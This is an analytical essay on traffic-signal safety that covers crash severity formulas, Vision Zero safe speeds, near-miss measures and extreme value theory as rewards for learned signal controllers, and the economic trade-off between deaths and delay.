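At 30 mph, hitting a pedestrian is almost twenty times as likely to do serious harm as hitting another car from the side. That difference in severity can outweigh a large difference in traffic. At the example junction, the left turn across oncoming traffic has a severity score of only 1.4%, because Porter and colleagues assume speeds of 15 and 25 mph there. Multiplying that score by the turn's exposure gives about 178,000. Suppose that 600 people a day use one of the crossings and 2,500 drivers turn right across it at 15 mph. The exposure is only 1.5 million, an eighth of the left turn's, but the severity score is 12%.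 The product is about 182,000, so the two conflicts deserve roughly equal attention.

### Where the coefficients come from

Both formulas are based on data from old crashes. The car formula is a model by Joksch, which Evans fitted in 1994 to American crashes from 1982 to 1991, before airbags were standard. Evans gave separate coefficients for people with and without seat belts, and for deaths and serious injuries. Porter and colleagues combined them using the mix of cases in crash data from 2014 to 2017.

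The pedestrian formula goes back to a federal study from the 1990s in which investigators reconstructed the speed of each impact. Tefft used it in 2013 to estimate risk at different speeds, but counted only injuries rated 4 or more. Another analysis of the study had found that the share of crashes with an injury rated 3 or more was 15 percentage points higher than the share with one rated 4 or more. Porter and colleagues therefore spread 15 points across the speed bands according to how many crashes fell in each. This seems to add too little, because the increase averages only about 5 points over all the crashes.

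Newer American data suggest that the resulting curve is still about right for ordinary cars at low speeds. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published curves in December 2024 that give an 18% risk of serious injury at 20 mph (Carrier Management, 2024), compared with 20% from the federal formula. The gap is larger at higher speeds and depends on the vehicle. At 35 mph, the IIHS risk is 52% for a car and 91% for a medium-sized pickup, according to Motor1, while the federal formula gives 62% for both.

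The car formula looks weaker, at least for side impacts. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by a British charity, collects estimates of the velocity change at which a side impact carries a 10% risk of serious injury. The estimates range from 20 km/h (Jurewicz and colleagues, 2016) to about 36 km/h, half the impact speed that Lubbe and colleagues found for modern cars in 2024. The federal formula reaches 10% for one car only at 59 km/h.

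Part of the gap arises because the studies counted different crashes and occupants. But the formula also treats a side impact like a frontal impact with the same velocity change, so its scores for side impacts are probably too low.

### Scoring a whole junction

To score a junction, Porter and colleagues multiply exposure by severity at every conflict point. They then multiply by factors for complexity, which grow with the number of lanes and the speed of the traffic that a person has to deal with. E is the average of the totals for four types of conflict: crossing, merging, splitting and those involving people on foot or on bicycles. The score is

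100 × e^(−E / 13,700,000)

so 100 is the best possible result and 0 the worst.

One of the complexity factors determines how much credit a signal gets for keeping movements apart. For a permitted turn, the factor is 1. Crash studies suggest that a protected turn has only about 1% of the risk, which would justify a factor of 0.01. But that depends on drivers obeying the signal, and in their examples Porter and colleagues allow only half the credit:

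0.01 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.5

Protecting a left turn therefore halves its contribution to E instead of nearly eliminating it. The 0.5 is a judgement that agencies may change. Johansson, a Swedish author on Vision Zero, holds that only physical separation counts. On that view, protecting the turn with a signal would not improve the score.

Large signalised junctions score poorly even with half the credit. One example is an urban junction of a six-lane and a four-lane road, both with a 45 mph limit, where 98,000 vehicles and 4,000 pedestrians and cyclists arrive each day. It scores 0, and none of the alternative layouts that could carry the traffic scores more than 1.

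A rural junction with stop signs on the minor road scores 94, although its limit is 55 mph (89 km/h) and a pedestrian hit at that speed has a 95% chance of death or serious injury. Hardly anybody walks there, so the exposure is small. Counting exposure is sensible for deciding where to spend money first, but it departs from Tingvall and Haworth, who ask whether a person could survive the crash without lasting harm. Low traffic doesn't affect that, though it does make the crash rarer.

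### Vision Zero's own speeds on the curves

The formulas can also test the 1999 speeds themselves.

| Crash at the 1999 speed | Severity score |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian hit at 30 km/h | 18% |
| Two cars at right angles, both at 50 km/h | 3% |
| Two cars head-on, both at 70 km/h | 35% |

Tingvall and Haworth assumed seat belts and the best current cars, so the blended coefficients slightly overstate the risk under their assumptions. With Evans's coefficients for belted occupants, the estimate falls to about 1% for the side impact and 26% for the head-on crash. Better cars would lower both further. Neither correction lowers the estimate for the pedestrian.

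The pedestrian figure means that nearly one in five people hit at the "safe" speed would die or suffer a serious injury. Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, including Tingvall, acknowledge in *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle* (2023) that no empirical data were available at the time to validate the 1999 speeds, and describe them as aspirations.

Both curves rise smoothly, with no threshold below which the body comes to no serious harm, although the word "tolerance" suggests one. Whoever sets a safe speed therefore first picks an acceptable risk, usually 10% per crash, and then reads the speed off the curve. The Road Safety Foundation explains that researchers have data on too few serious injuries at low speeds to estimate smaller risks reliably. It accepts that some people would still die at the 10% level.

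The allowed speed depends heavily on the risk level chosen. For two cars colliding at right angles, the federal formula gives a risk of 10% per crash at 70 km/h and 1% at 38 km/h. For pedestrians, it gives 10% at about 21 km/h and 2% even for a stationary car, so no speed meets a 1% limit. The 2% figure is an artefact of the curve's shape and shows that the lowest part of the curve is unreliable.

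A 10% risk per crash is also not small at a busy junction. If drivers there had 20 collisions a year, each at that limit, about two would kill or seriously injure someone. "Tolerance" is a point someone has chosen on a risk curve, and a programmer who wants a controller to respect it has to enter a figure.

### Newer proposals for safe speeds

Several groups have revised the 1999 speeds. The table gives their proposals in km/h, with the Road Safety Foundation's converted from miles per hour.

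| Where the crash could be | Tingvall and Haworth, 1999 | Autoliv, 2022 | Rizzi and colleagues, 2023 | Road Safety Foundation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 | 25 | 5–7, or 40 with a clear view | 32, or 16 where many people walk |
| Cars from the side | 50 | – | 60 | 48 |
| Cars head-on | 70 | 55 | 80 | 48 |

Autoliv, which makes safety equipment for cars, worked from German crash data and the 10% rule. The Road Safety Foundation asked a panel of experts to weigh the published studies, also with a 10% limit. For pedestrians, the studies pointed to impact speeds of about 12 to 18 mph. To avoid false precision, the panel chose 20 mph, or 10 mph near places such as schools and hospitals. On the federal curve, the risk at 20 mph is twice the panel's limit. Where lorries mix with cars, the panel would limit speeds to 20 mph at junctions and on roads where vehicles can meet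 head-on.

Rizzi and colleagues instead set the acceptable impact speed for pedestrians at zero, because a pedestrian knocked over by a car can be seriously injured just by hitting the road. The safe travel speed then depends on whether the car can stop in time. They would allow walking pace where someone might step out from behind a parked car, and 40 km/h where the car's sensors have a clear view and nobody can reach its path within a second or two.

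Their higher figures also assume cars from 2030 or later, which brake automatically and do not let the driver go faster than the sensors can handle. They expect all Swedish cars to meet that standard by about 2050. The technology is still well short of it. Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) found in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash* that automatic braking reduces crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, but not by enough to protect them at today's speed limits. If the braking fails at 40 km/h, the risk to the pedestrian is 32% according to the federal curve.

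At a signalised junction, the revisions matter most for turning traffic. Under the 10% rule, the 30 km/h cap in the Kuwaiti specification would have to fall to a little over 20 km/h, which calls for a tight corner or a raised crossing. The IIHS curves give a similar speed, reaching 10% at around 15 mph (24 km/h), according to Auto Service World. If the authority cannot slow turning drivers that much, the specification's red arrow and measures that make drivers obey it become more important.

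### Limits of the formulas

Porter and colleagues use travel speed in place of impact speed, and they assume the travel speed unless an agency has its own data. For traffic going straight on the major road, they base it on the posted limit. For most other movements they use a fixed range, such as 10 to 20 mph for a right turn off the major road. Travel speed overstates impact speed when drivers brake before a crash, as many do. The Road Safety Foundation cites an average reduction of 6 km/h before a car hits a pedestrian, which at 50 km/h would lower the severity score from 50% to 39%. The estimate tends to be too low for drivers who speed and for those who run a red light on the minor road, where the method assumes that traffic starts from a standstill.

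The formula also assumes that both vehicles have the same mass. When two cars differ in weight, the lighter one can undergo a velocity change up to 20% larger than the formula assumes, according to the Road Safety Foundation. Because the risk curve is so steep, that doubles the risk to the people inside. In a crash with a heavy lorry, the car undergoes almost all of the velocity change, so the error is far larger. Vehicle height is missing too, though IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) reports that taller front ends magnify the effect of speed on pedestrians.

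The formulas also don't account for the pedestrian's age. Tefft estimated that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faces about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. The federal curve rises from 32% at 25 mph to 62% at 35 mph. A city that designed its crossings for the average pedestrian would give its oldest residents much less protection than the score implies.

The method leaves out rear-end crashes in queues, although signals cause some of them. Porter and colleagues expect that adding them would change little, and by their measure they are right, since a car that runs into a stationary one at 30 km/h has a severity score of about 0.1%. But Rizzi and colleagues cite a 10% risk of long-term whiplash symptoms at the same velocity change. Doctors may rate a neck injury as minor on the Abbreviated Injury Scale even if it lasts for years, whereas Vision Zero is about harm from which people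 do not recover. The case for accepting more rear-end collisions to prevent one side impact holds only if the rear-end collisions are slow.

Nobody has yet validated the junction score against records of deaths and serious injuries. Porter and colleagues say this was not possible with existing crash models, which mostly omit speed and the number of people on foot. The method has also spread slowly. Banerjee, Luo and colleagues built a spreadsheet version for T-junctions in California (*Safe System Research and Implementation Final Report*, 2025), but stopped because the Federal Highway Administration was developing its own tool, which was still a test version.

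The severity formulas are useful for a learned controller because they need only speeds and an angle, which a simulator can supply for every pair of vehicles. The exposure term is much less useful because it uses daily flows, which stay the same however the signal divides its cycle. Two timing plans that protect the same turns would get the same score, even if one had three times as many yellow lights an hour.

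## Counting near misses when deaths are too rare to learn from

A severity score estimates the harm if a crash happens. Comparing two signal timings also requires an estimate of how likely a crash is under each. Deaths would be the most faithful measure of that likelihood, but they are far too rare to learn from.

A junction with 0.02 deaths a year would have one every fifty years on average. If its signal had a 90-second cycle, it would complete about 350,000 cycles a year, or about 17.5 million per death. Alsaqabi's controller trained on about 125,000 cycles, if each step was one green light. Even a perfectly realistic simulation of that length would produce only 0.007 deaths on average, so more than 99 training runs in 100 would end without one.

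Counting serious injuries as well as deaths helps somewhat. Swedish police recorded seven to eight serious injuries for every death in 2025. At that ratio, one cycle in about two million would end in a death or a serious injury, and a training run has far fewer cycles than that.

Rare events are also unreliable evidence when they do occur. Suppose a junction runs each of two timing plans for fifty years, with one death expected under the first and two under the second. Chance matters so much with numbers this small that the safer plan would have fewer deaths only about three times in five. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) points out that engineers face the same problem when they look for dangerous junctions in police records. Crashes are infrequent and random, so it takes a long time to see from the records that something needs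 fixing.

### Three substitutes for a crash

Researchers therefore count conflicts, or near misses, in which two road users would have collided if neither had braked or swerved. The idea goes back to the Swedish researcher Hydén, who drew a pyramid with ordinary encounters at the bottom, then conflicts, then crashes, and deaths at the tip. A surrogate safety measure is a number that shows how close an encounter came to a crash, and three such measures are in common use.

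Time to collision is the time left before two road users hit each other if both keep their present speed and path. Suppose a car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) is 20 metres behind a car travelling at 6 metres per second. The gap closes at 8 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. This time rises again once the driver behind brakes, and researchers usually keep the lowest value.

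The cut-off for a conflict is a convention. *Adaptive traffic signal safety and efficiency improvement* (2024), a study of a learned controller, uses three seconds, which would include this example. To map dangerous conflicts, *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses 1.5 seconds, which would exclude it. A modified time to collision also allows for acceleration. If the car in front is braking, so that the closing speed grows by 2 metres per second every second, the collision is 2 seconds away instead of 2.5.

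Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a turning car's path at 10.0 seconds and the car gets there at 11.2, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds.

Post-encroachment time picks up near misses that time to collision leaves out. If two cars cross the same point half a second apart, they are never on a collision course, so their time to collision is infinite, even though the first car would have been hit if it had been slightly slower. *PRISA* (2026), a study of roadside laser sensors, therefore recommends time to collision for rear-end conflicts and post-encroachment time for crossing ones. Turning cars are also difficult to assess because the usual calculation assumes straight paths. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, instead project each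 car's rectangular outline along the curve its driver is steering.

Hard braking is the simplest of the three because it needs data from only one vehicle. A driver who slows from 50 to 20 km/h in two seconds brakes at 4.2 metres per second squared, well above the comfortable rate of about 3 that engineers use to calculate yellow times. Any threshold between those two rates would count this as hard braking. The measurement does not show what the driver braked for, and it misses drivers who never brake.

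None of the three indicates how severe the crash would have been. A post-encroachment time of 1.2 seconds can occur with a car travelling at 10 km/h or at 50 km/h.

### Where the measurements come from

Calculating time to collision and post-encroachment time requires tracking the position of every road user several times a second. Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, did this at three signalised junctions in Queensland, filming each site for four weekdays with cameras on poles 6.5 metres high. One program found the road users in every frame, another linked these detections into tracks, and a calibration converted positions in the picture into positions on the road. Drones and roadside lasers can supply the same kind of data.

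Connected vehicles, which transmit their own position and speed, are another source. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, identified hard braking from the wheel speeds of ordinary cars using Android Auto for navigation.

### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate extreme rainfall and wind speeds, can turn a record of conflicts into an estimate of crash risk. It uses the pattern of the near misses to estimate how often one would be close enough to be a crash. This avoids assuming a fixed ratio, such as one crash for every 10,000 conflicts, that might not hold at every junction. Hussain and colleagues apply the theory in four steps.

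1. They divide the recording into blocks, each one signal cycle long.
2. From each block they keep only the closest near miss and put a minus sign in front of it. A modified time to collision of 1.8 seconds becomes −1.8, so larger numbers are now more dangerous, and a crash is at zero.
3. They fit a standard curve, the generalised extreme value distribution, to these numbers. It has a location μ, a spread σ and a shape ξ, which sets how quickly the tail thins out.
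4. They calculate how much of the curve lies above zero. This is the estimated crash risk for one cycle.

The formula for the last step is

R = 1 − exp(−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ))

For an invented junction with μ = −1.8, σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2, the term in square brackets is 0.1, and raising it to the fifth power gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 per cycle. At 350,000 cycles a year, the engineer can estimate a rate of about 3.5 crashes a year without waiting for one to happen.

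But the result is very sensitive to the spread. If the spread were 10% smaller, the curve would end exactly at zero and the estimated risk would be nil, while a spread 10% larger would give an estimate of about 70 crashes a year. Anyone using this method needs a lot of data to estimate the spread precisely, and even then should report a wide range.

Some researchers prefer to keep every near miss beyond a threshold instead of one per block. Hewett, Fawcett and colleagues (2023), in *Using Extreme Value Theory to Evaluate the Leading Pedestrian Interval*, do so because using blocks discards most of the data. But near misses cluster at busy times, and treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The usual remedy, keeping one per cluster, left only 107 of 17,467 near misses at one of their junctions, so they modelled the dependence instead. At that junction,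 they counted gaps of up to 5.7 seconds between a pedestrian and a car as extreme. Few people would call that a near miss, so the method has to extrapolate a long way to collisions.

### A crash risk for every cycle

The risk has to vary from one cycle to the next to give a controller feedback. Hussain and colleagues let μ depend on the number of vehicles in the cycle, their average speed, the growth of the queue, and the platoon ratio, which is higher when more of the traffic arrives on green. If heavier traffic moved μ from −1.8 to −1.7 in the example, the risk for that cycle would be more than seven times as high. The reward can then be −R, which the controller receives every 90 seconds.

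The fitted curve often ends below zero, so the controller receives the same R, exactly zero, for a fairly safe cycle as for a very safe one. Zheng and Sayed (2020), in *A novel approach for real time crash prediction at signalized intersections*, therefore also calculate a "return level", roughly the closest near miss to expect in such a cycle. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Machine Learning Study on Two Signalized Intersections* (2023) describes a controller that researchers trained with R and, separately, with the return level as its reward. Essa (2021), in *Real-time Safety and Mobility Optimization of Traffic Signals in a Connected-vehicle Environment*, used a simpler reward, the negative of the predicted number of rear-end conflicts summed over all lanes.

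The controller in these systems predicts near misses from traffic conditions instead of observing them as it runs. It uses formulas that researchers fitted once to filmed near misses. In one of Essa's formulas, raising the platoon ratio by 0.5 cuts predicted near misses by about a third if everything else stays the same. The platoon ratio rises when more cars arrive on green, which also cuts delay. A reward for reducing predicted near misses therefore overlaps heavily with the usual reward for reducing delay, and it doesn't account for pedestrians.

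### How well conflicts predict crashes

The best check is to compare the estimates with recorded crashes. Hussain and colleagues did this using five years of rear-end crashes, counting only those on the same weekdays, in daylight and in fair weather.

| Junction in Queensland | Recorded crashes | Estimated crashes | Range of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appleby–Stafford | 6 | 4.7 | 0–32 |
| Beaudesert–Granard | 16 | 10.4 | 0–31 |
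| Logan–Kessel | 9 | 6.0 | 0–30 |

The method did impressively well to rank the junctions correctly from four days of film at each. However, all three estimates were too low, by between a fifth and a third, and the ranges are so wide that they barely distinguish one site from another. The comparison also covers only five-year totals, so nobody can use it to check the risk of a single cycle, which a controller would use as its reward.

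Side-on crashes matter more for Vision Zero. In an early Purdue University study, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed signalised junctions in Indiana for eight hours each and measured post-encroachment times between crossing vehicles. Junctions with more short times had more recorded right-angle crashes. The extreme value estimates looked promising but varied widely because eight hours was too short. In a simulation, a few weeks of observation gave estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts. If that holds on the street, it would save engineers a lot of time, but a few weeks is still long for software that is supposed to learn from every signal cycle.

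The evidence for pedestrians is more indirect. Hewett and colleagues compared post-encroachment times between pedestrians and left-turning cars before and after a city gave pedestrians a five-second head start at eight junctions. Within a few months, the gaps had grown at most of the treated crossings. This result agrees with the crash studies of head starts in New York, but Hewett and colleagues did not compare their own sites with crash records.

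Hard braking has the largest datasets, but the results are mixed. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight signalised junctions which found that hard braking correlated strongly with rear-end crashes over four and a half years. The link was clearest for braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line.

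Li and colleagues compared hard braking with police-reported crashes across California and Virginia. Eighteen times as many stretches of road had hard braking as had a recorded crash, so braking data can cover places with no recorded crashes. Stretches with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the strength of the link differed more than tenfold. If their model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. An engineer could not use one state's conversion factor in the other. The crashes also included every severity, and many were on motorways.

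### Near misses in a simulator

During training, a learned controller's near misses come from simulated drivers, and in most simulators those drivers are programmed to keep a safe distance. Essa compared rear-end conflicts in a simulation with those in 54 hours of video. The Federal Highway Administration's standard tool for finding conflicts in simulated traffic miscounted them by 87% on average, and by 55% after calibration. Predicting the conflicts from simulated queues and flows instead reduced the error to 19% after calibration.

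Liu and colleagues tested whether simulated near misses predict real crashes. They simulated five signalised junctions in Leeds with SUMO, the simulator that Alsaqabi used, and applied extreme value theory to the results. With SUMO's standard driver models, every prediction was either zero or statistically invalid. They then used a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic in 19 countries. The near misses simulated with this model gave predictions within the margin of error of the crash records at all five junctions, but at only three when they pooled the repeated runs.

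The range of acceptable predictions was wide because the crash records covered only three years. At one junction with a single recorded crash, any prediction between 0.01 and 1.86 crashes a year would have passed. The learned drivers also crashed sometimes, but those crashes were useless for estimating the real crash rate. At the junction with 2.67 recorded crashes a year, the estimate based on them was more than 47,000 a year.

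Liu and colleagues used the standard models without calibrating them to each site, because a junction that hasn't been built has no traffic to film. Earlier studies that calibrated them got usable predictions. An engineer retiming an existing signal can film the traffic, so SUMO may do better there than it did in Leeds. The learned drivers are also slow to simulate, taking about ten hours for each hour of traffic. A controller like Alsaqabi's trains on at least a hundred days of traffic, which would take nearly three years at that speed unless many computers shared the work.

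### Common conflicts and deadly ones

Much of this research concerns rear-end conflicts, partly because they are so common. Hussain and colleagues say they chose them in part because conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians would have made a smaller sample. Essa's reward and the 2024 controller study also use only rear-end conflicts. At junctions, Vision Zero is most concerned with crashes in which cars hit pedestrians or strike other cars side-on, which are much rarer in the data.

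A controller that minimises the number of conflicts will therefore mostly reduce rear-end ones. The table shows how that can go wrong by comparing two timing plans over one day. The counts are invented, and the severity scores come from the federal formulas. Plan A uses permitted turns, while plan B uses protected turns, which add phases and so make more drivers stop.

| Type of conflict | Severity score | Plan A | Plan B |
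|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, at 30 km/h into a stationary car | 0.1% | 200 | 300 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 1.4% | 20 | 2 |
| Turning car and pedestrian | 12% | 10 | 2 |
| All conflicts | | 230 | 304 |
| Conflicts weighted by severity | | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Plan A has about a quarter fewer conflicts than plan B but three times the weighted total. A controller that minimizes the plain count would choose plan A, and one that minimizes the weighted count would choose plan B.

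The weighted total treats every type of conflict as equally likely to become a crash, which is surely wrong. In this example, though, plan A would be safer only if rear-end conflicts were more than about twelve times as likely as the others to become crashes. The speeds matter more. If drivers ran into the back of the queue at 60 km/h, the severity score for a rear-end crash would be about 1.5%, and the two plans would be roughly equal. Fast rear-end crashes can do serious harm. Hussain and colleagues report that about a quarter of the more than 3,500 rear-end crashes in Queensland in 2022 caused death or serious injury. That figure covers all roads, and "serious" is probably a police category rather than a medical rating.

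Weighting by severity also makes the reward noisier. Under plan A, pedestrian conflicts are 4% of the events but contribute about 70% of the weighted total. The signal runs 960 cycles a day, and a pedestrian conflict occurs once in every 96 cycles. This feedback is slow, but a controller can learn from it, which it could not do from one death in 17.5 million cycles.

A plain count of conflicts can miss important effects of signal timing. The Federal Highway Administration's *Balancing Safety and Capacity in an Adaptive Signal Control System* (2010) changed one setting at a time in a simulation and counted the conflicts. On a main road with three signals, lengthening the cycle beyond its optimum reduced conflicts of every type. A controller rewarded for reducing that count would tend towards long cycles, despite the long waits for pedestrians. Changing the yellow and all-red times had only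 a marginal effect on conflicts, although well-timed yellows reduce injury crashes on real streets. The likely reason is that simulated drivers rarely run red lights, so changing those times could prevent few conflicts.

Red-light running is also a problem for extreme value theory, which treats a crash as an extreme outcome of the same process that produces near misses. That is plausible for drivers who follow too closely, since some of them will brake too late. It is less plausible for a drunk driver who speeds through a red light, because sober drivers' near misses contain little information about how often that happens. Li and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that events used as a substitute for crashes should have similar causes and a frequency that correlates strongly with crash frequency. Validation studies mostly test only the correlation.

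Researchers can partly address this by measuring each type of conflict separately and recording speeds as well as times. Liu and colleagues note that some researchers have already used conflicts to predict severe and less severe crashes separately, but this takes additional measures, more complex models and more crash data than Liu's team had for Leeds.

### Injuries missing from the records

Anyone who calibrates conflicts against crashes relies on police records, which are incomplete. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* compared American police-based data with hospital data and found that the police figures for non-fatal injuries were about 16% too low for pedestrians and about 37% too low for cyclists.

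The police data contain 63 of every 100 injured cyclists and 84 of every 100 injured pedestrians. A model that learned its weights from those records would undervalue a cyclist's injury by a quarter relative to a pedestrian's. An engineer can correct for this if hospital figures are available, although some of the unrecorded cyclists were probably injured away from any junction. The Leeds comparison avoided the problem by counting only crashes between vehicles, which left out pedestrians and cyclists.

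### People the sensors miss

Songchitruksa and Tarko found automatic video detection too inaccurate to use, so they measured the times by hand, frame by frame. Even the better of their two systems needed a steady camera, a clear view and no more than one straight-on lane per approach. Detection has improved greatly since then, but Hussain and colleagues still checked the tracks and corrected errors before using them, which nobody can do for a controller that has to act within seconds.

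Their cameras ran from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and Hewett and colleagues' data came from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. So neither study shows how well the method works late at night, when empty roads allow the kind of speeding that led Portland to rest its signal on red. Roadside lasers should depend less on daylight than ordinary cameras because they supply their own light.

Connected vehicles can report their positions in the dark, but only some cars have the equipment. If 20% do, and each reports only its own position, both cars in a conflict will be visible 4% of the time. Models that predict conflicts from queues and flows can work with partial data, but the U.S. Department of Transportation warns that there may be little safety benefit when fewer than 20% of vehicles are equipped. Pedestrians and most cyclists transmit nothing. Conflicts involving people the sensors miss aren't counted, so a junction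 with poor detection at night could appear safer after dark than by day.

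## Weighing deaths against delay

At the Kuwaiti junction, protecting the left turns adds about 8.5 seconds to the average wait of drivers going straight on. To decide whether that is worthwhile, transport economists have a standard method of converting the deaths and the delay into money and comparing the totals. Dividing the value of a death by the value of an hour of delay gives an exchange rate, the number of hours of delay that count as equal to one death. Swedish authorities routinely make such calculations, although the first ethical rule of Vision Zero seems to forbid them.

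### The value of a statistical life

Economists base the value of a statistical life on what people would give up for a slightly smaller chance of dying, not on the worth of any particular person's life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $137 for a measure that cuts their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million, and the measure would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $13.7 million.

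One way to find out what people would pay for safety is to study choices they already make. If a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,370 a year more than a similar safe job, the people who take it are accepting the same rate of $13.7 million per expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions job choices and purchases as private decisions in which safety matters. The alternative is to survey people about what they would pay for a safer road or car.

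Neither method is very reliable. Workers may not know the risks of their jobs, or may have no better offer. Survey respondents find it hard to picture a risk of 1 in 100,000, and may offer about the same amount for a risk reduction ten times as large. Poorer people also can't afford to pay as much for the same safety, which is one reason to apply a single average value to everyone.

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 prices and $13.7 million in 2024 prices, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department raises it as prices and real incomes grow.

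Sweden's figure was 46.4 million kronor in 2024 (Persson, 2025), or roughly $4.4 million at that year's exchange rate, up from 4.2 million kronor in 1985. In 2018, Trafikverket raised it from 24 million to 40.5 million kronor, according to The Local's *Sweden’s traffic regulator increases 'value' of road safety* (2018). That increase alone would make a measure just about break even if its only benefit was lives saved and that benefit had previously been valued at 60% of its cost.

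The country that adopted Vision Zero therefore assigns a death about a third of the value that the United States does. This is weak evidence of how much either country cares about preventing deaths, because the figures also depend on incomes and estimation methods.

### The value of an hour

The value of travel time is usually a share of hourly income. Older American guidance, summarised in the online guide *Travel Time*, used half the wage for local personal trips and the full wage for business trips and for time spent walking to public transport or waiting for it. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* says the government needs such a value partly because safety rules sometimes slow people down.

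The federal value of travel time for 2026 is $21.80 per person per hour for local personal travel, in 2024 prices. California's transport department lists it beside the state's own default of $16.45, in 2021 prices (Caltrans, 2026).

At the federal values, one death equals

$13,700,000 / $21.80 ≈ 628,000 hours

which is about 72 years of waiting without a break. California's value of time, combined with the federal value of a life for 2021, gives about 717,000 hours instead. For Sweden, an assumed value of 100 kronor an hour would give 464,000.

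### The exchange rate at a junction

Suppose 40,000 people pass through a junction every day and a new timing costs each of them one second. Together they lose 11 hours a day, or about 4,060 hours a year, which the federal value makes worth $88,000. If V is the value of a life, v the value of an hour, n the number of people a day and d the delay in seconds, the time it takes for the delay to equal one death is

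T = 3600·V / (365·n·d·v)

years. For one second it comes to 155 years. The table does the same for three safety measures at the Kuwaiti junction, as if everybody there lost as much time as drivers going straight on along the arterial.

| Change | Added wait per person | Delay equals one death every |
|---|---|---|
| Any change costing one second | 1 second | 155 years |
| Three-second all-red after each phase | about 6 seconds | 26 years |
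| Seven-second head start for pedestrians | 6.7 seconds | 23 years |
| Protected left turns | 8.5 seconds | 18 years |

If protected turns prevented every death at a junction with 0.02 deaths a year, the benefit would be $274,000 a year, compared with about $750,000 of lost time. If there are also seven or eight serious injuries for every death, and each counts as a tenth of a death, preventing them would raise the benefit to about $480,000. Preventing minor injuries and damage to cars would add something, but an economist using these numbers could well recommend permitted turns, even though protected turns are the clear choice under Vision Zero.

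Under the same method, safety can far outweigh delay where people die more often. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides from the US Department of Transportation for grant applicants, uses the example of an invented railway crossing where trains hold up 1,000 cars a day for two minutes each and seven people have died in ten years. A $50 million project would separate the road from the track. The department values the time saved at $403,155 a year and the deaths prevented at $9.59 million a year, so safety provides 96% of the benefit. The project pays for itself over ten years, but the time savings alone would repay only about 6% of the cost.

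So the outcome depends on the number of preventable deaths per person delayed. At a busy junction with few deaths, the weighing will usually favour shorter waits, even though the traffic there may be capable of killing someone on any day.

Estimates of the time saved by reducing delay are also less reliable than they look. On congested roads, faster journeys attract more traffic, which reduces the time saved, and the US Department of Transportation (2024) tells applicants to account for this. Retiming a signal to save each driver five seconds may save only three once the extra traffic arrives.

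Discounting, which gives later benefits less weight, matters little for signal timing because the delay and the deaths occur in the same years, but it matters a great deal for a roundabout, which costs money now and saves lives for decades. The department's 2024 guidance used a rate of 3.1% a year, at which preventing a death twenty years from now counts for 54% as much as preventing one today. Its 2026 slides use 7%, which lowers that figure to 26%. The higher rate makes retiming a signal look better relative to rebuilding the junction, the reverse of the Safe System ranking.

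### What Vision Zero objects to

Tingvall wrote in 1997 that society must always take an opportunity to save life, unless a more cost-effective action would produce the same safety benefit. Under this rule, an engineer can choose the cheaper of two ways to save a life, but can't decide that a life isn't worth saving because drivers' time is worth more.

Under cost-benefit analysis, once an authority has adopted every measure whose benefits justify its cost, the remaining deaths are considered efficient, and there is no reason to look for further measures until prices or technology change. The junction in the example above, with permitted turns and one death every fifty years, would need no further work by that standard, but under Vision Zero it would still be faulty and its engineers would be accountable to the next victim.

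A second complaint is that the sum leaves out who gains and who loses. Tens of thousands of drivers each save a few seconds, while someone else dies, perhaps a pedestrian who has never owned a car. Paying to reduce one's own risk is different from accepting convenience in exchange for a risk to other people, but the standard value of a statistical life is the same in both cases.

### The case for making the trade

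Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, gave the most serious reply in 1999. He argued that eliminating one cause of death may be so expensive that it leaves less money for controlling others, and total mortality rises. He based this partly on the fact that people in richer societies live longer, so a policy that makes a country poorer should increase mortality. In 2003 he added that road safety policy in Norway and Sweden was inefficient, and that choosing measures by cost-benefit analysis would prevent more deaths.

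Defenders of Vision Zero have a good answer to the argument that safety spending causes deaths by lowering incomes. Money spent on safer roads becomes other people's income, so the cost of a regulation is not simply a loss to the country. Researchers also poorly understand why wealth and long life are linked, and people in more equal societies tend to live longer. Nobody can therefore calculate how many deaths a barrier causes by dividing its cost by a fixed amount per death.

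That answer is less effective against Elvik's simpler point about budgets. If an authority spends its last million on a junction where it will prevent one death in fifty years, it can't spend that million where it would prevent five. Tingvall largely concedes this in the proviso about cost-effectiveness, since it lets the authority begin with the measures that save the most lives for the money.

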